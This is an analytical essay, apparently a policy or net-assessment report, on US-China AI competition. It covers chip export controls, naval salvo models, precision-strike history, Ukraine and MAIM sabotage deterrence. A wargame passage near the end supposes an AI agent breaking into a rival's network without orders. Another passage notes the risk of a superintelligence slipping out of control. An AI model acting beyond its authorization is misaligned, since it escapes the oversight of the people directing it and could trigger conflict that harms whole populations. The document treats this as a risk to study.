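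Edelman says the money comes largely from the companies' advertising and other existing revenue, and partly from pension funds. He thinks the idea of a US-China race is built more deeply into policy in Beijing than in Washington, where officials use it more as an after-the-fact justification for energy projects and light regulation.

The analyst should therefore expect American spending to depend heavily on share prices and on what rival laboratories do. Local opposition to data centres could slow that spending more than anything Beijing announces. Like the Soviet bureaus, the laboratories would probably keep building regardless of what the other country did, though losing customers to Chinese models can still influence them.

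The same motives explain why American companies keep most of their best models closed. They can charge for access, and they have enough computing power to serve many customers. Chan suggests that the government pay them to develop open models. The payment would be unnecessary if releasing such models already suited the companies.

### Attitudes to catastrophe

Bill Drexel thinks the United States and China handle technological danger differently. His *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025) compares their influence on warfare, state power, genetic engineering and catastrophic risk. He writes that, despite government regulations, China's "deficient safety culture" is probably the greatest source of catastrophic AI risk that the two countries can influence. He also thinks America's emphasis on existential risk has backfired, because developing countries suspect that safety rules will hold them back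 and China can offer them a more hopeful story.

His argument has developed over several years. In Foreign Affairs (2023), he and Hannah Kelley wrote that Beijing's eagerness to speed up progress had invited disaster before. In a report for CNAS (2024), he and Caleb Withers judged AI catastrophes especially likely to start in China, because the Party combines fast development with censorship and a record of mishandling crises. Censorship adds to the risk because it can keep engineers and officials from hearing about accidents and learning from them.

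Drexel concludes that the United States should extend its lead as far as possible. He rates the prospects for cooperation on catastrophic risk as "medium-low", which is better than in his other three areas. The Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race*, a supportive reply, agrees that direct cooperation has been an illusion so far but would keep the option open.

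*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) cites Drexel and Kelley's article among the arguments that AI's benefits in the contest with China justify rapid adoption. Its main charge is that AI technologists use the supposed arms race to discard safety thresholds that the United States established in the nuclear age. If so, an assessor cannot assume that an American lead is safe. Chan also says that private companies are still largely responsible for AI safety but lack the means to enforce it alone.

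China's record is more mixed than the phrase "deficient safety culture" suggests. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, describe a new Chinese frontier AI safety body that faces serious obstacles at home. In November 2026 the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Days later, President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but China's published record of their meeting adds little detail. Despite this official concern, Chinese models are not yet as safe as American ones. Chan cites tests in which they were worse at resisting prompts designed to get around their safeguards.

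Drexel's case is therefore stronger on censorship than on concern about advanced AI. He wants a longer American lead because he expects near-equal capabilities to produce a race to the bottom. But if haste makes China dangerous, a longer lead could make Beijing hurry more, as the chip controls did in chipmaking.

### Which asymmetries may last

Using an advantage can make it end sooner. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese chips had nearly 41 per cent by 2025. Chan expects export controls to keep slowing Chinese AI in the near term but to speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer term. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of the most advanced kind of lithography machine, though commercial use is probably years away.

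The durations below are rough judgments, and they assume that AI does not itself greatly speed up chipmaking, construction or research.

| Asymmetry | Favours | How long it may last | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to advanced chips | United States | Several years | Chinese lithography machines that work at scale, or much looser American export rules |
| Private capital | United States | As long as investors stay patient | A stock market crash, or poor returns on data centres |
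| Speed of adding electricity | China | Five to ten years | Faster American permits and grid connections |
| Supply chains for robots and electronics | China | A decade or more | Large-scale production in the United States or allied countries |
| Skill at getting results from scarce compute | China | A year or two | American developers adopting the methods that Chinese laboratories publish |
| Free models that foreign users can adapt | China | A few years | Strong American open-weight models, or Chinese officials refusing export licences |
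| Government push for adoption | China, if it leads to useful work | Until at least 2030 | Shrinking local budgets, or officials chasing targets on paper |
| Laboratories devoted to AGI | United States if AGI comes soon, China if diffusion matters more | Perhaps only a few years | Chinese companies pursuing the same goal with enough chips |
| Freedom to report accidents | United States | Decades, unless the political systems change | Independent reporting in China, or American companies hiding their failures |

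## Projecting a competition in which both sides have advanced AI

Several of the advantages in that table may last only a few years, so an assessor also has to consider a competition in which the United States and China both have very capable AI. As with the strait between Aldmark and Brenne, the assessor does this by extending current trends and building scenarios from the results.

Watts (2013), in *The Evolution of Precision Strike*, treats population and economic growth as fairly predictable, and the effect of new weapons on war as much less so. Where trends can't be projected reliably, assessors can reason from earlier periods of rapid change, as the Office did in its best-known study.

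### The 1992 report

The idea behind the study came from Soviet officers. In the late 1970s the United States began Assault Breaker, a research programme on how to hit tanks far behind the front line. An airborne radar would track the moving vehicles, and missiles would release guided munitions above them. Soviet theorists called this combination of sensors, accurate weapons and automated command a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff, wrote in 1984 that new conventional weapons would become nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction.

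Marshall wanted to know whether the Soviets were right. In August 1991 he told a small group of advisers that he planned an assessment, although he was not sure one was possible. He gave the job to Andrew Krepinevich, an army officer on his staff. Krepinevich finished the study, *The Military-Technical Revolution*, in July 1992 and published it ten years later. It concluded that a major change in warfare had begun (Krepinevich, 2002).

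By his definition, a military-technical revolution requires both new technology and changes in how armed forces fight and organise.

Krepinevich found that rivals responded to past military revolutions in different ways. In the American Civil War, both sides were slow to see how rifled guns and railways had changed the battlefield, so neither gained much. Only Germany mastered the new land warfare before 1940. The United States and Japan both saw the potential of aircraft carriers, so neither dominated at sea as Germany did on land. The payoff from nuclear weapons was so obvious that countries with the need and the means soon began competing.

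He thought 1992 resembled the early 1920s, with one or two decades of change still to come. He expected warfare to become a contest between "hiders" and "finders", because anything that sensors could identify and track would probably not survive. Tanks, crewed aircraft, large surface warships and large satellites would therefore become less central. Armed forces would be able to strike targets across an entire country at once, without first having to defeat its army.

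Krepinevich also judged a long American monopoly on such weapons impractical, because other industrial countries already had the technology or soon could. Germany and Japan headed his list of countries that could compete immediately, and he put China in a group that might begin to compete in about ten years.

Marshall was more tentative. In a memorandum of 2 May 1994, which Air & Space Forces Magazine later excerpted, he wrote that a revolution over the next 20 to 30 years "remains a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one. He expected other countries to use the same technologies in ways that would create unforeseen dangers for the United States. He concluded from the 1920s and 1930s that the countries that do well early in a war have already worked out how to fight with their new weapons, reorganised and trained. He wanted the United States to lead in this preparation even more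 than in technology.

American forces changed a great deal. Guided weapons made up less than 8 per cent of the munitions they used in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, but more than 60 per cent in 2003. Other countries changed much more slowly than people had expected. Watts found in 2013 that long-range precision strike was still almost an American monopoly, so the forecast's timing was wrong, even if the Office deserves credit for foreseeing the direction of change.

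He gave two reasons for the slow spread. Most countries had no pressing need to strike moving targets on the other side of the world, and doing so is very hard. A missile can hit an airbase if given the right coordinates, but to hit a moving target, a military has to find it, pass on its position and attack within minutes. In 1991 American aircrews had almost no success against Iraq's mobile missile launchers, even when the launchers had just revealed their positions by firing.

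### When all the major powers have precision weapons

Watts and Krepinevich later studied what they called a *mature precision-strike regime*, in which all major rivals have accurate long-range weapons and the sensors to aim them. Both had worked in the Office and were by then at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), a Washington think tank that Krepinevich led, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analysts would be. CSBA's *The Likely Future Course of the Revolution in Military Affairs* (2010), a study for the Pentagon, acknowledges that nobody will really know what such a regime looks like until American forces have had to adapt to a well-armed opponent.

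Krepinevich (2014), in *Maritime Warfare in a Mature Precision-Strike Regime*, expects the contest between hiding ships and finding them to be crucial in naval warfare. A fleet that could not locate enemy ships would waste its missiles, so each side would try to keep the other from finding its ships by jamming its communications, breaking its codes or corrupting its data. A fleet might also pretend it could not find enemy ships to lure them into range. Commanders would have trouble knowing when it was safe to move.

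Some zones would become too dangerous to enter routinely. Land-based missiles and aircraft could threaten ships hundreds of miles from the coast, and where two rivals' zones met, Krepinevich foresees a "no man's land" for surface ships. Warships would mostly stay outside it, making short dashes in to attack. Watts fears that many such zones would Balkanise the world and keep American forces out of parts of Asia and the Middle East. But he notes that they could also protect weaker countries from China, since Japan could create one, as could Vietnam with American help.

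Defence would often cost more than attack. The US Army was developing a guidance kit that screws into the nose of an ordinary artillery shell, with a target price of under $3,000. At 30 kilometres, half of all unguided shells land within about 260 metres of the target, and the kit cuts that distance to 30 metres. Watts describes defence against shorter-range ballistic missiles as at a cost disadvantage, so he suggests developing lasers for it. But long-range weapons are still expensive, so even major powers would have a limited number of them. Krepinevich therefore thinks it might be worth armouring ships again, because an attacker would have to use more of its scarce missiles on each one.

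The incentive to strike first is the most worrying feature. Russian writers cited in the 1992 report argued that a defender who waited for the first attack would become less and less able to recover from it, so defence might have to begin with a pre-emptive strike.

A war that opens quickly could still be long. Maurer (2023), in *The Future of Precision-Strike Warfare*, expects that great powers could end up in long conventional stalemates after each has wrecked the other's ability to project power. In such a war, surprise might decide what survives the first day, and after that neither side could safely advance.

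### The salvo equation

Wayne Hughes, a retired navy captain at the US Naval Postgraduate School, put the advantage of firing first into a simple equation. Lanchester's model describes continuous gunfire, but modern warships can launch most of their missiles in a single burst, or salvo. Hughes (1992), in *The Value of Warship Attributes in Missile Combat*, subtracted the missiles that the defenders stop from the missiles that the attackers fire, then divided by the number of hits needed to put one ship out of action. With simpler letters than his, Red's losses are:

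Red's losses = (mB − sR) / h

B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red ships. Each Blue ship fires m well-aimed missiles, each Red ship stops s incoming missiles, and h hits disable a Red ship. Blue's losses follow from the same formula with the sides exchanged. A negative result means no losses, and a fleet cannot lose more ships than it has.

Suppose each side has ten ships. Every ship fires four missiles and can stop three, and one hit disables it. If both sides fire together, each loses (40 − 30) / 1 = 10 ships, its whole fleet. If every ship can stop four missiles instead, each side loses (40 − 40) / 1 = 0 ships.

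Now let Blue's missiles arrive before Red has fired.

| Missiles each ship stops | Losses if both fire together | Losses if Blue fires first |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Blue 10, Red 10 | Blue 0, Red 10 |
| 3.5 on average | Blue 5, Red 5 | Blue 0, Red 5 |
| 4 | Blue 0, Red 0 | Blue 0, Red 0 |

In the middle row, Blue's first salvo removes half of Red's launchers. Red's five remaining ships can then fire only 20 missiles at a fleet that can stop 35, so Blue escapes unharmed. Tougher ships reduce the damage but not the temptation to fire first. If a ship that stops three missiles also takes two hits to disable, each side loses five ships in a simultaneous exchange, but Blue still escapes unharmed if it fires first.

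The table also shows how sensitive the result is to the number of missiles each ship can stop. If an admiral thinks each of his ships can stop four, he has no reason to fire first. If he fears that each can stop only three, he could lose the whole fleet by waiting. He probably won't know which is true until the missiles arrive, and the opposing admiral has the same problem.

Hughes (1995), in *A salvo model of warships in missile combat*, found that having more ships was consistently the greatest advantage. Twenty of the ships above, each able to stop three missiles, are an even match for ten ships that are twice as good in every respect, each firing eight missiles, stopping six and taking two hits to disable. Each fleet fires 80 missiles and stops 60, and the remaining 20 are exactly enough to disable all twenty ordinary ships or all ten better ones. Hughes also found that as firepower outgrows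 survivability, results become unstable and the stronger fleet can no longer count on winning.

Cowden, in *Distributed Maritime Operations*, uses the equation to examine hiding. In his example, each side has six ships, and each ship fires eight missiles, stops six incoming ones and is disabled by 2.64 hits. If both sides fire at once, each loses (48 − 36) / 2.64 ≈ 4.5 ships. He then splits one fleet into two groups of three. If the enemy finds only one group but both groups fire at the enemy together, the divided fleet loses three ships and does the same damage as before. If the groups cannot coordinate, the enemy can overwhelm one of them and lose nothing. Spreading out to hide therefore works only while the groups can communicate.

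Hughes never meant the equation to predict battles. It counts ships that are disabled rather than sunk, and sinking a ship takes two to four times as much ordnance. His basic version leaves out how far the missiles can fly and how well each side can find the other. He cites a thesis by T. R. Beall, who showed that simple equations can reproduce past naval battles if the analyst knows who was surprised, which ships fired and how often they hit, but nobody knows these things before a battle. Cowden recalls that six bombs sank four aircraft carriers at Midway in 1942, while five kamikaze aircraft failed to sink one destroyer off Okinawa.

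### The test in Ukraine

The war that began with Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 is the closest thing so far to a test of these forecasts, because both sides have used guided weapons and drones in large numbers. The test is imperfect because Ukraine relied heavily on foreign intelligence and weapons, and neither side had everything that Krepinevich associated with a first-rank power.

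The naval forecast did well. In April 2022 two Ukrainian missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it eventually used missiles and explosive drone boats to drive most of the Russian fleet out of the western Black Sea. On land, by 2025, small drones had made it dangerous to move in daylight within several miles of the front. Air defence was also costly, since some of the missiles that can shoot down Russia's long-range attack drones cost millions of dollars each, while the drones cost tens of thousands.

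Firing first helped Russia much less than the salvo table suggests. Its opening strikes failed to destroy most of Ukraine's aircraft and air defences, many of which had moved shortly beforehand, so Ukraine could still fight back. Missiles that hit an empty airfield are not well aimed in Hughes's sense, however accurate they are.

The 1992 report was most wrong about the pace of war. Krepinevich described conventional operations moving towards a single, simultaneous attack on the functions an enemy most depended on, with fairly quick strategic results. Ukraine and Russia instead fought for years from trenches, much of the time with unguided artillery. Maurer's stalemate describes the war better, though he published it more than a year into the fighting. Krepinevich also expected the new warfare to be too expensive and technically demanding for most countries, and cheap drones weakened that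 barrier. But Russian jamming made several satellite-guided weapons far less accurate, which fits his expectation that rivals would quickly look for countermeasures.

Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, thinks the idea of a revolution in war is mistaken. The CSBA study cites his 2005 argument that none of the existing definitions identifies a single period of revolutionary change in war since 1918. The study objects that he makes this more plausible by leaving out nuclear weapons. That objection to his general claim is reasonable, but it has little bearing on Ukraine, where the fighting was conventional.

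Biddle applied his argument to Ukraine in Foreign Affairs in 2023. He found that weapons there were more lethal than older ones, but that losses were in line with those of the world wars because soldiers had adapted by spreading out, digging in and using cover. How well each side did this explained more of the results than its technology did. In September 2022 Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv, but its attack in the south the following summer stalled against deep minefields and trenches. The weapons had changed little between the two attacks, so they cannot explain the different results.

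This is strong evidence against any forecast based on weapons alone. But Biddle was writing before drones became common, and by 2025 Ukrainian officials attributed most casualties to them. If well-trained troops can no longer concentrate for an attack without drones finding them, his explanation fits the later war less well than its first 18 months. A successful large offensive against a defender with plenty of drones would favour Biddle, while repeated failure by skilled and well-supplied attackers would favour Krepinevich.

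His disagreement with Biddle is also smaller than it looks. The 1992 report repeatedly warned that technology achieves little without new ways of fighting, and Marshall made much the same point in 1994. This matters for assessing AI because two armed forces could get very different results from the same models.

### What carries over to AI

Precision weapons took decades to spread, whereas Chinese developers match new American models within months. The obstacles that Watts described could still slow down military use, because a country that downloads an open-weight model also needs a network of satellites, radars and trained operators. In 2030, an assessor might therefore find that two rivals have nearly equal models but only one has connected its models to its sensors and weapons.

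Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, interviewed senior national security officials and experts for OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in how governments see AI. Interviewees often named armed forces' adoption of AI as the decisive factor, and none was confident they could predict the outcome. The comparisons below are therefore starting points for scenarios.

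In *cyber conflict*, similar models would tend to find similar flaws. Suppose Blue and Red use the same software, and any capable enough model can find the same 100 flaws in it. Blue gets such a model five months before Red, about as long as Zhipu took to match Mythos Preview at building attacks. Blue's developers fix 90 of the flaws before Red catches up. Red can still use the other ten, or 55 on a hospital computer that has installed only half of the fixes.

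A fleet can survive if it stops enough missiles, but one remaining flaw may let an attacker into a network. Network defenders do have an advantage that a fleet lacks, because a single repair can protect every computer that installs it. The balance therefore depends heavily on how quickly ordinary organisations install updates, and that speed has little to do with which side has the better model.

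The incentive to attack first also changes. A side that knows of a secret software flaw may want to use it soon, because the flaw becomes worthless once the rival's model finds it and the rival's developers repair it. But a cyberattack seldom prevents retaliation, since the target can keep copies of its models and hacking tools on computers elsewhere. In the salvo table, Blue gained from firing first only because Red's disabled ships could not fire back. The incentive would be much stronger if most of a country's AI ran in a few large data centres that an attack could shut down.

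*Decision speed* applies more directly. Krepinevich's Russian sources expected time to become scarce in a crisis, and the people Pruet and colleagues interviewed warned that AI would leave even less time for decisions. If both sides cut their response time from an hour to a minute, neither gains an advantage, but both lose 59 minutes in which someone might have recognised a false alarm. Watts notes that American forces have kept people in charge of decisions to attack. An officer who believes the rival's system can respond in seconds would find that practice harder to defend.

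AI might instead make crises easier to manage. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Sarah Kreps argues that the period before AGI is the most dangerous because neither side knows what the other can do. She thinks AGI could later improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed is itself dangerous because it pushes companies and governments to cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which is hard to expect while leading developers keep their strongest models to themselves. A fast, secret race would leave each side unsure of the other's capabilities and add the pressure to cut corners.

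AI can help both sides in the contest between hiding and finding. It can pick out a submarine's faint traces in a mass of sensor data, but it can also plan less predictable routes for the submarine or design better decoys. Pruet and colleagues ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The field would then make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines went on its first patrol.

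The tenfold figure is an assumption, and in the example only research on finding submarines speeds up. A rival with similar AI could also speed up research on making submarines quieter. Navies would still have to build the new sensors and place them in the ocean, which takes ships, money and years. An assessor should estimate how much faster each kind of research would go and how soon either navy could use the results.

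Submarines matter so much because they help to preserve the *nuclear balance*. The United States and China can each expect terrible retaliation after attacking the other, provided that some of the victim's nuclear weapons survive. Suppose Red has 200 weapons that could reach Blue, and AI helps Blue to destroy 95 per cent of them in a surprise attack. That success rate would be excellent in a naval battle, but here the ten surviving weapons could destroy ten of Blue's cities.

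James Fearon, another contributor to the collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to make such an attack safe. Blue could never rehearse it under real conditions, and Red could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a warhead. He is equally doubtful that AGI would produce a perfect missile defence. Watts quotes a contrary view from Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who wrote in 2013 that better accuracy, better sensors and smaller arsenals had made strikes on nuclear forces more feasible than ever. But a strike that is more feasible is still far from safe, and Fearon's argument is strongest when both sides have advanced AI, because the defender can use it to hide its weapons.

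Leaders could still act on a false belief. Karl Mueller points out in the same collection that stability depends on what decision-makers think a technology can do. If Red's leaders feared that Blue would soon be able to disarm them, they might attack Blue's data centres first. Blue could lower that risk by hardening or concealing the data centres so that an attack seemed unlikely to succeed, but concealment would also increase the uncertainty that worries Kreps.

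AI could also affect nuclear risk by changing the balance of conventional forces. Watts writes that Russia lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons because its conventional forces were inferior. If AI gave one country a large conventional advantage, its rival might do the same, even if both sides' nuclear weapons remained safe.

### Where the analogy fails

A missile has one main use, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology that can affect research, industry and government as well as combat. Pruet and colleagues argue that such technologies have often influenced the balance of power more than particular weapons. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, which was built for merchant ships and let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. A competition between two countries with advanced AI may have no single exchange that an equation could describe. Their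 cyber forces could be evenly matched for years while one country used AI to build a much stronger economy.

AI also costs little to copy. A missile can be fired only once, but a military can run the same model thousands of times and restore it from a backup after an attack. Computing power limits how much AI it can run, so the country with more chips is in some ways like the fleet with more ships. Hughes's finding about the advantage of numbers suggests that a large supply of slightly weaker AI could be worth more than a small supply of the best. That may hold for searching satellite images or controlling decoys, but not for a task that only the better model can do.

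The 1992 report expected many of the important technologies to come from civilian industry. But armed forces still had to combine them into weapons, and Krepinevich thought skill at this would protect America's lead. By contrast, AI companies sell a product that is already useful to a hacker or a military planner, and they may sell it in many countries. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the collection from RAND and Pennsylvania, note that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, while nuclear programmes need facilities that outsiders can observe. An inspector verifying a limit on military AI would need extensive access to a country's economic and military secrets. An assessor trying to count a rival's military AI would face much the same difficulty and would not have an inspector's access.

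Finally, Hughes's equation assumes that ships fire when their commanders order them to. An AI agent can act in ways that nobody intended, and the other side might mistake the result for a deliberate attack. The Control team in a wargame could test this by having Blue's system break into a Red network without orders, then telling Red's players about the intrusion but not its cause. If they retaliated before Blue's players discovered what had happened, the assessor would have found a route to war that the salvo table omits.

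## Moving from diagnosis to strategy

Marshall wanted assessors to stop at a diagnosis, but officials usually ask for one because they want to act on it. A *competitive strategy* is a plan that sets one side's lasting strengths against the other's lasting weaknesses. In the dispute over the strait, Aldmark's assessor found that Brenne's ships start to break down after about three weeks. A minister who wanted to exploit this would try to make any confrontation last, perhaps by paying Aldmark's fishermen to stay ashore for a winter so that nobody pressed for an early settlement. Brenne might respond by building a dry dock, which would take years and use up money it could have spent on more ships. It might instead plan to seize more on the first morning, before its ships began to break down, which would make a crisis more dangerous for both countries.

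Diagnosis is hard to keep separate from strategy, partly because an assessor who calls something a weakness usually has some use for it in mind. Brenne's missing dry dock matters only in a long quarrel, so just calling it a weakness hints that Aldmark should prolong any quarrel. Assessors also learn which findings their superiors like, and may start looking for weaknesses to exploit instead of problems the two sides share.

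Marshall himself did not keep diagnosis and strategy separate. The National Interest points out that he said net assessment could not give concrete advice, yet he consistently favoured weapons that could destroy Soviet nuclear forces before they were used. In the late 1980s he was both the Pentagon's chief net assessor and a member of the group that chose topics for competitive strategies. His diagnoses could still have been right, but their readers needed to know which policies he preferred.

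### American bombers and Soviet air defence

The best-known competitive strategy is the American effort to keep bombers that could fly deep into the Soviet Union. By the 1960s long-range missiles could deliver nuclear weapons much faster, which weakened the case for a new bomber. Marshall thought bombers were still useful because, as long as the United States had them, Moscow would keep spending money on air defence rather than on its navy or on missiles aimed at America.

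He based this on how the Soviet Union had behaved. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) describes Marshall's work with a RAND colleague, Joseph Loftus, on Soviet military spending. German air raids on Moscow had left a deep impression on Soviet leaders, and air defence had its own armed service, which was powerful enough to protect its budget. Until the early 1960s the Soviet Union spent more on air defence than on long-range nuclear forces, and it still devoted 15 per cent of its military budget to air defence while the United States was cutting its own air defence. McNamara called this "the greatest single military error in the world". Marshall and Schlesinger thought the United States should encourage it.

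Schlesinger made the argument to President Ford in a memorandum of December 1974. He wanted to build the B-1, a bomber designed to fly low enough to evade radar, and wrote that it would "force large air defense expenditures" and so use up money that Moscow might otherwise spend on more worrying programmes. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, notes that McNamara had already used the same argument in January 1966 as part of his case for buying bombers. President Carter cancelled the B-1 in 1977, and President Reagan revived it four years later.

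Ekman, an American air force colonel, tried to work out whether the United States had paid more for its bombers than the Soviet Union had for its air defences. The Soviet Union fielded over 10,000 surface-to-air missile systems, and one appraisal put their cost at $120 billion. Ekman estimated that the United States had spent about $128 billion in 1987 dollars buying its bombers and the tankers that refuelled them. The Soviet figure excludes radars, guns and fighter aircraft, while the American one excludes crews, bases and later upgrades. The totals therefore can't show which side paid more, but the same expense would have been a greater burden on the much smaller Soviet economy.

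Even with complete totals, an assessor would still need to know how much *extra* each side spent. Suppose the United States spends an additional $30 billion on bombers, and the Soviet Union spends $120 billion on air defence. If the Soviet Union would otherwise have spent $60 billion, the bombers led to another $60 billion in Soviet spending, twice what they cost. If it would have spent $110 billion anyway, they led to only $10 billion, a third of what they cost.

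Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Ekman calls the bombers "a qualified success" but accepts that the air defence service might have won the money whatever the Americans did. He also quotes another scholar as saying that nobody had studied the interaction in detail using Russian sources. Strategists at CSBA say more confidently that the B-1 made Moscow invest in air defence "at the expense of offensive capabilities". But the Soviet Union had paid for both before. By 1975 it had 1,572 land-based intercontinental missiles, about 50% more than the United States.

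The best evidence that Moscow did respond comes from the mid-1980s, when the United States was deploying the B-1, cruise missiles and a new ballistic missile in Europe. Balzer reports that Soviet spending on territorial air defence rose by 8 per cent. That suggests some American influence, but cruise missiles may have caused more of the increase than bombers did.

Marshall's argument required the Soviet habit to be predictable but still open to influence by American bombers. The evidence for the habit is good, but the evidence that the bombers affected it is much weaker. They may have mattered mainly by giving the air defence service a reason to resist cuts. To test that, a historian would have to check Soviet records for whether anyone proposed such cuts and, if so, how the service defeated them.

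### The Competitive Strategies Initiative

In February 1986 the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that he would make competitive strategies a major theme of his department. Andre compares the method to chess. Planners had to work through at least an American move, a Soviet response and an American counter-response, and judge the result over 15 to 20 years or more. A good move might draw Soviet money into less threatening forces or make existing Soviet weapons obsolete. Planners could also decide that the United States should not compete in some areas.

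The most thorough attempt dealt with a conventional war in Europe. In July 1987 a task force of 15 people began with more than 100 Soviet weaknesses, and by October it had reduced them to four proposals. One was to attack Soviet airbases, with unmanned aircraft going in first, and another was to hit moving Soviet forces from beyond the range of their artillery. Andre notes that the task force was largely recommending what Soviet theorists already called a reconnaissance-strike complex.

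These ideas threatened the armed services' budgets, because the technologies that the task force favoured included few of the crewed aircraft and other major systems that the services usually prioritised. When Weinberger's office asked which programmes already supported the initiative, a senior official in one service replied that the service's current budget plan was a competitive strategy. A committee tested the proposals with wargames and computer simulations and concluded that they would strengthen deterrence, but congressional auditors found that the simulations did not clearly support this conclusion.

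In November 1988 the deputy defence secretary signed a memorandum that effectively derailed the initiative. People who had worked on it believed that the services and the Joint Staff were behind the memorandum. By 1990 the office that ran the initiative had only one officer left. Andre found that in all that time the council of senior officials had never recommended a decision directly related to the long-term competition with Moscow, and the defence secretary had never made one. Andre wrote his review for that office, so he had little reason to exaggerate the initiative's failure, though he may have been too hard on its opponents.

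Soviet writers published scores of worried articles about the initiative. The articles may have influenced Soviet leaders, but they are not evidence that Moscow changed its spending. The Pentagon failed to predict how its own services would respond to the initiative, even though it had a method for predicting an opponent's moves.

### Chip export controls

American controls on chip sales to China are the clearest competitive strategy in AI. They rely on the United States and its allies designing and making almost all of the best AI chips and the machines that produce them. Around 2020 the Alliance for Securing Democracy applied Marshall's 1972 framework to AI and recommended that democracies exploit this chokepoint. It considered allies America's main advantage, and the controls depend on allies because a Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines.

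The policy has changed direction several times.

| Date | American policy | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bans sales of the most advanced AI chips | Companies buy weaker chips that Nvidia designs to satisfy the rules |
| April 2025 | Blocks the weaker chips too | Huawei offers systems that link hundreds of its own chips |
| August 2025 | Allows the weaker chips again, for a share of the revenue | Officials discourage companies from buying them |
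| September 2025 | Extends controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Restricts exports of rare earths, before both sides suspend these measures for a year |
| December 2025 | Announces that it will allow sales of the H200 | Limits imports |

The export controls use China's dependence on American chips to deny it computing power, whereas the decision to allow H200 sales was meant to prolong that dependence. This required Beijing to let Chinese companies buy the chips. The newsletter AI Central reports that Washington required the chips to stay in China, while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad. In April 2026 the American commerce secretary confirmed that Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China.

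The export controls have probably reduced the computing power available to Chinese developers. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts this, despite its doubts about the policy, but adds that DeepSeek still released a highly competitive model by managing memory better and training on synthetic data. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats Huawei's weakness as evidence that the controls work. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, agrees and puts Nvidia's best chips at five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. Neither comparison shows how Huawei would have done without the controls, since Nvidia also leads companies that face none.

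China's lag of four to eight months is equally hard to interpret. It could mean that the controls failed, or that China would have caught up without them. Liang Wenfeng's complaint that DeepSeek was short of chips rather than money supports the second reading, because he was describing what limited his own company.

Chinese firms' share of the country's AI chip market can rise without any increase in their production. A rising share therefore doesn't by itself show that the controls spurred Chinese substitutes, though people who think they did often cite it. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports a projection that Chinese firms will supply half of the market in 2026, up from about 41 per cent in 2025. A similar rise, from 40 to 50 per cent, would occur if local firms kept supplying 40 units of computing power while imports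 fell from 60 units to 40. Local firms would be producing no more than before, and Chinese buyers would be getting less computing power in total.

Production plans are better evidence. AI Central reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, plans to double its capacity for fairly advanced chips in 2026, using older machines that the controls were supposed to make inadequate. Huawei's history also suggests that restrictions lead China to make more of its own chips. Brookings' *Ball game's over* recounts that the company lost access to American chips under an earlier embargo, then released a phone in 2023 with an advanced processor made by SMIC.

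Beijing would have subsidised chipmakers even without the controls, though, just as Moscow was already in the habit of spending on air defence. CSIS notes that Chinese capacity to make simpler chips grew four times as fast as world demand between 2014 and 2025, and much of that period came before the 2022 controls. The controls probably made the effort more urgent and gave Chinese companies more reason to buy from local suppliers, who could then use the revenue to improve. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* adds that companies turned to local chips because American rules might change again. If so, Washington's reversals caused some of the shift to local suppliers.

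The controls also push China towards one of its strengths. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* describes a Huawei system that rivals Nvidia's by using five times as many chips and much more energy. China is short of good chips but adds electricity quickly, so this approach is easier for China than for most countries. A planner in Weinberger's office would have wanted a move that made China compete where it was weak.

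Whether the export controls have worked depends on their goal, as the newsletter Eye on China says. If the next two or three years decide who leads in AI, delaying China is worthwhile even if it leads to a stronger Chinese chip industry later. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* quotes a defender of the controls as saying that they impose "a large differential cost" on China despite smuggling. If the contest lasts 20 years, the same controls look much worse. The case for them therefore depends heavily on the view that AI competition is a sprint, and an official who sees it as a marathon should want stronger evidence that the delay will last.

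### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a more drastic strategy. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country close to building superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) would threaten every other country. It might use the system to dominate them, or lose control of it, which could harm them all. Rivals would therefore have good reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

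*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a situation in which a government that bids for dominance in AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already exists. A rival could begin with spying, go on to covert tampering and cyberattacks, and finally bomb data centres. This threat should deter each government from making such a bid. To make deterrence more stable, the paper recommends that governments make clear how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities, and let rivals see more of what AI projects are doing. It also opposes a secret American Manhattan Project for AI, because China would probably notice it and feel threatened.

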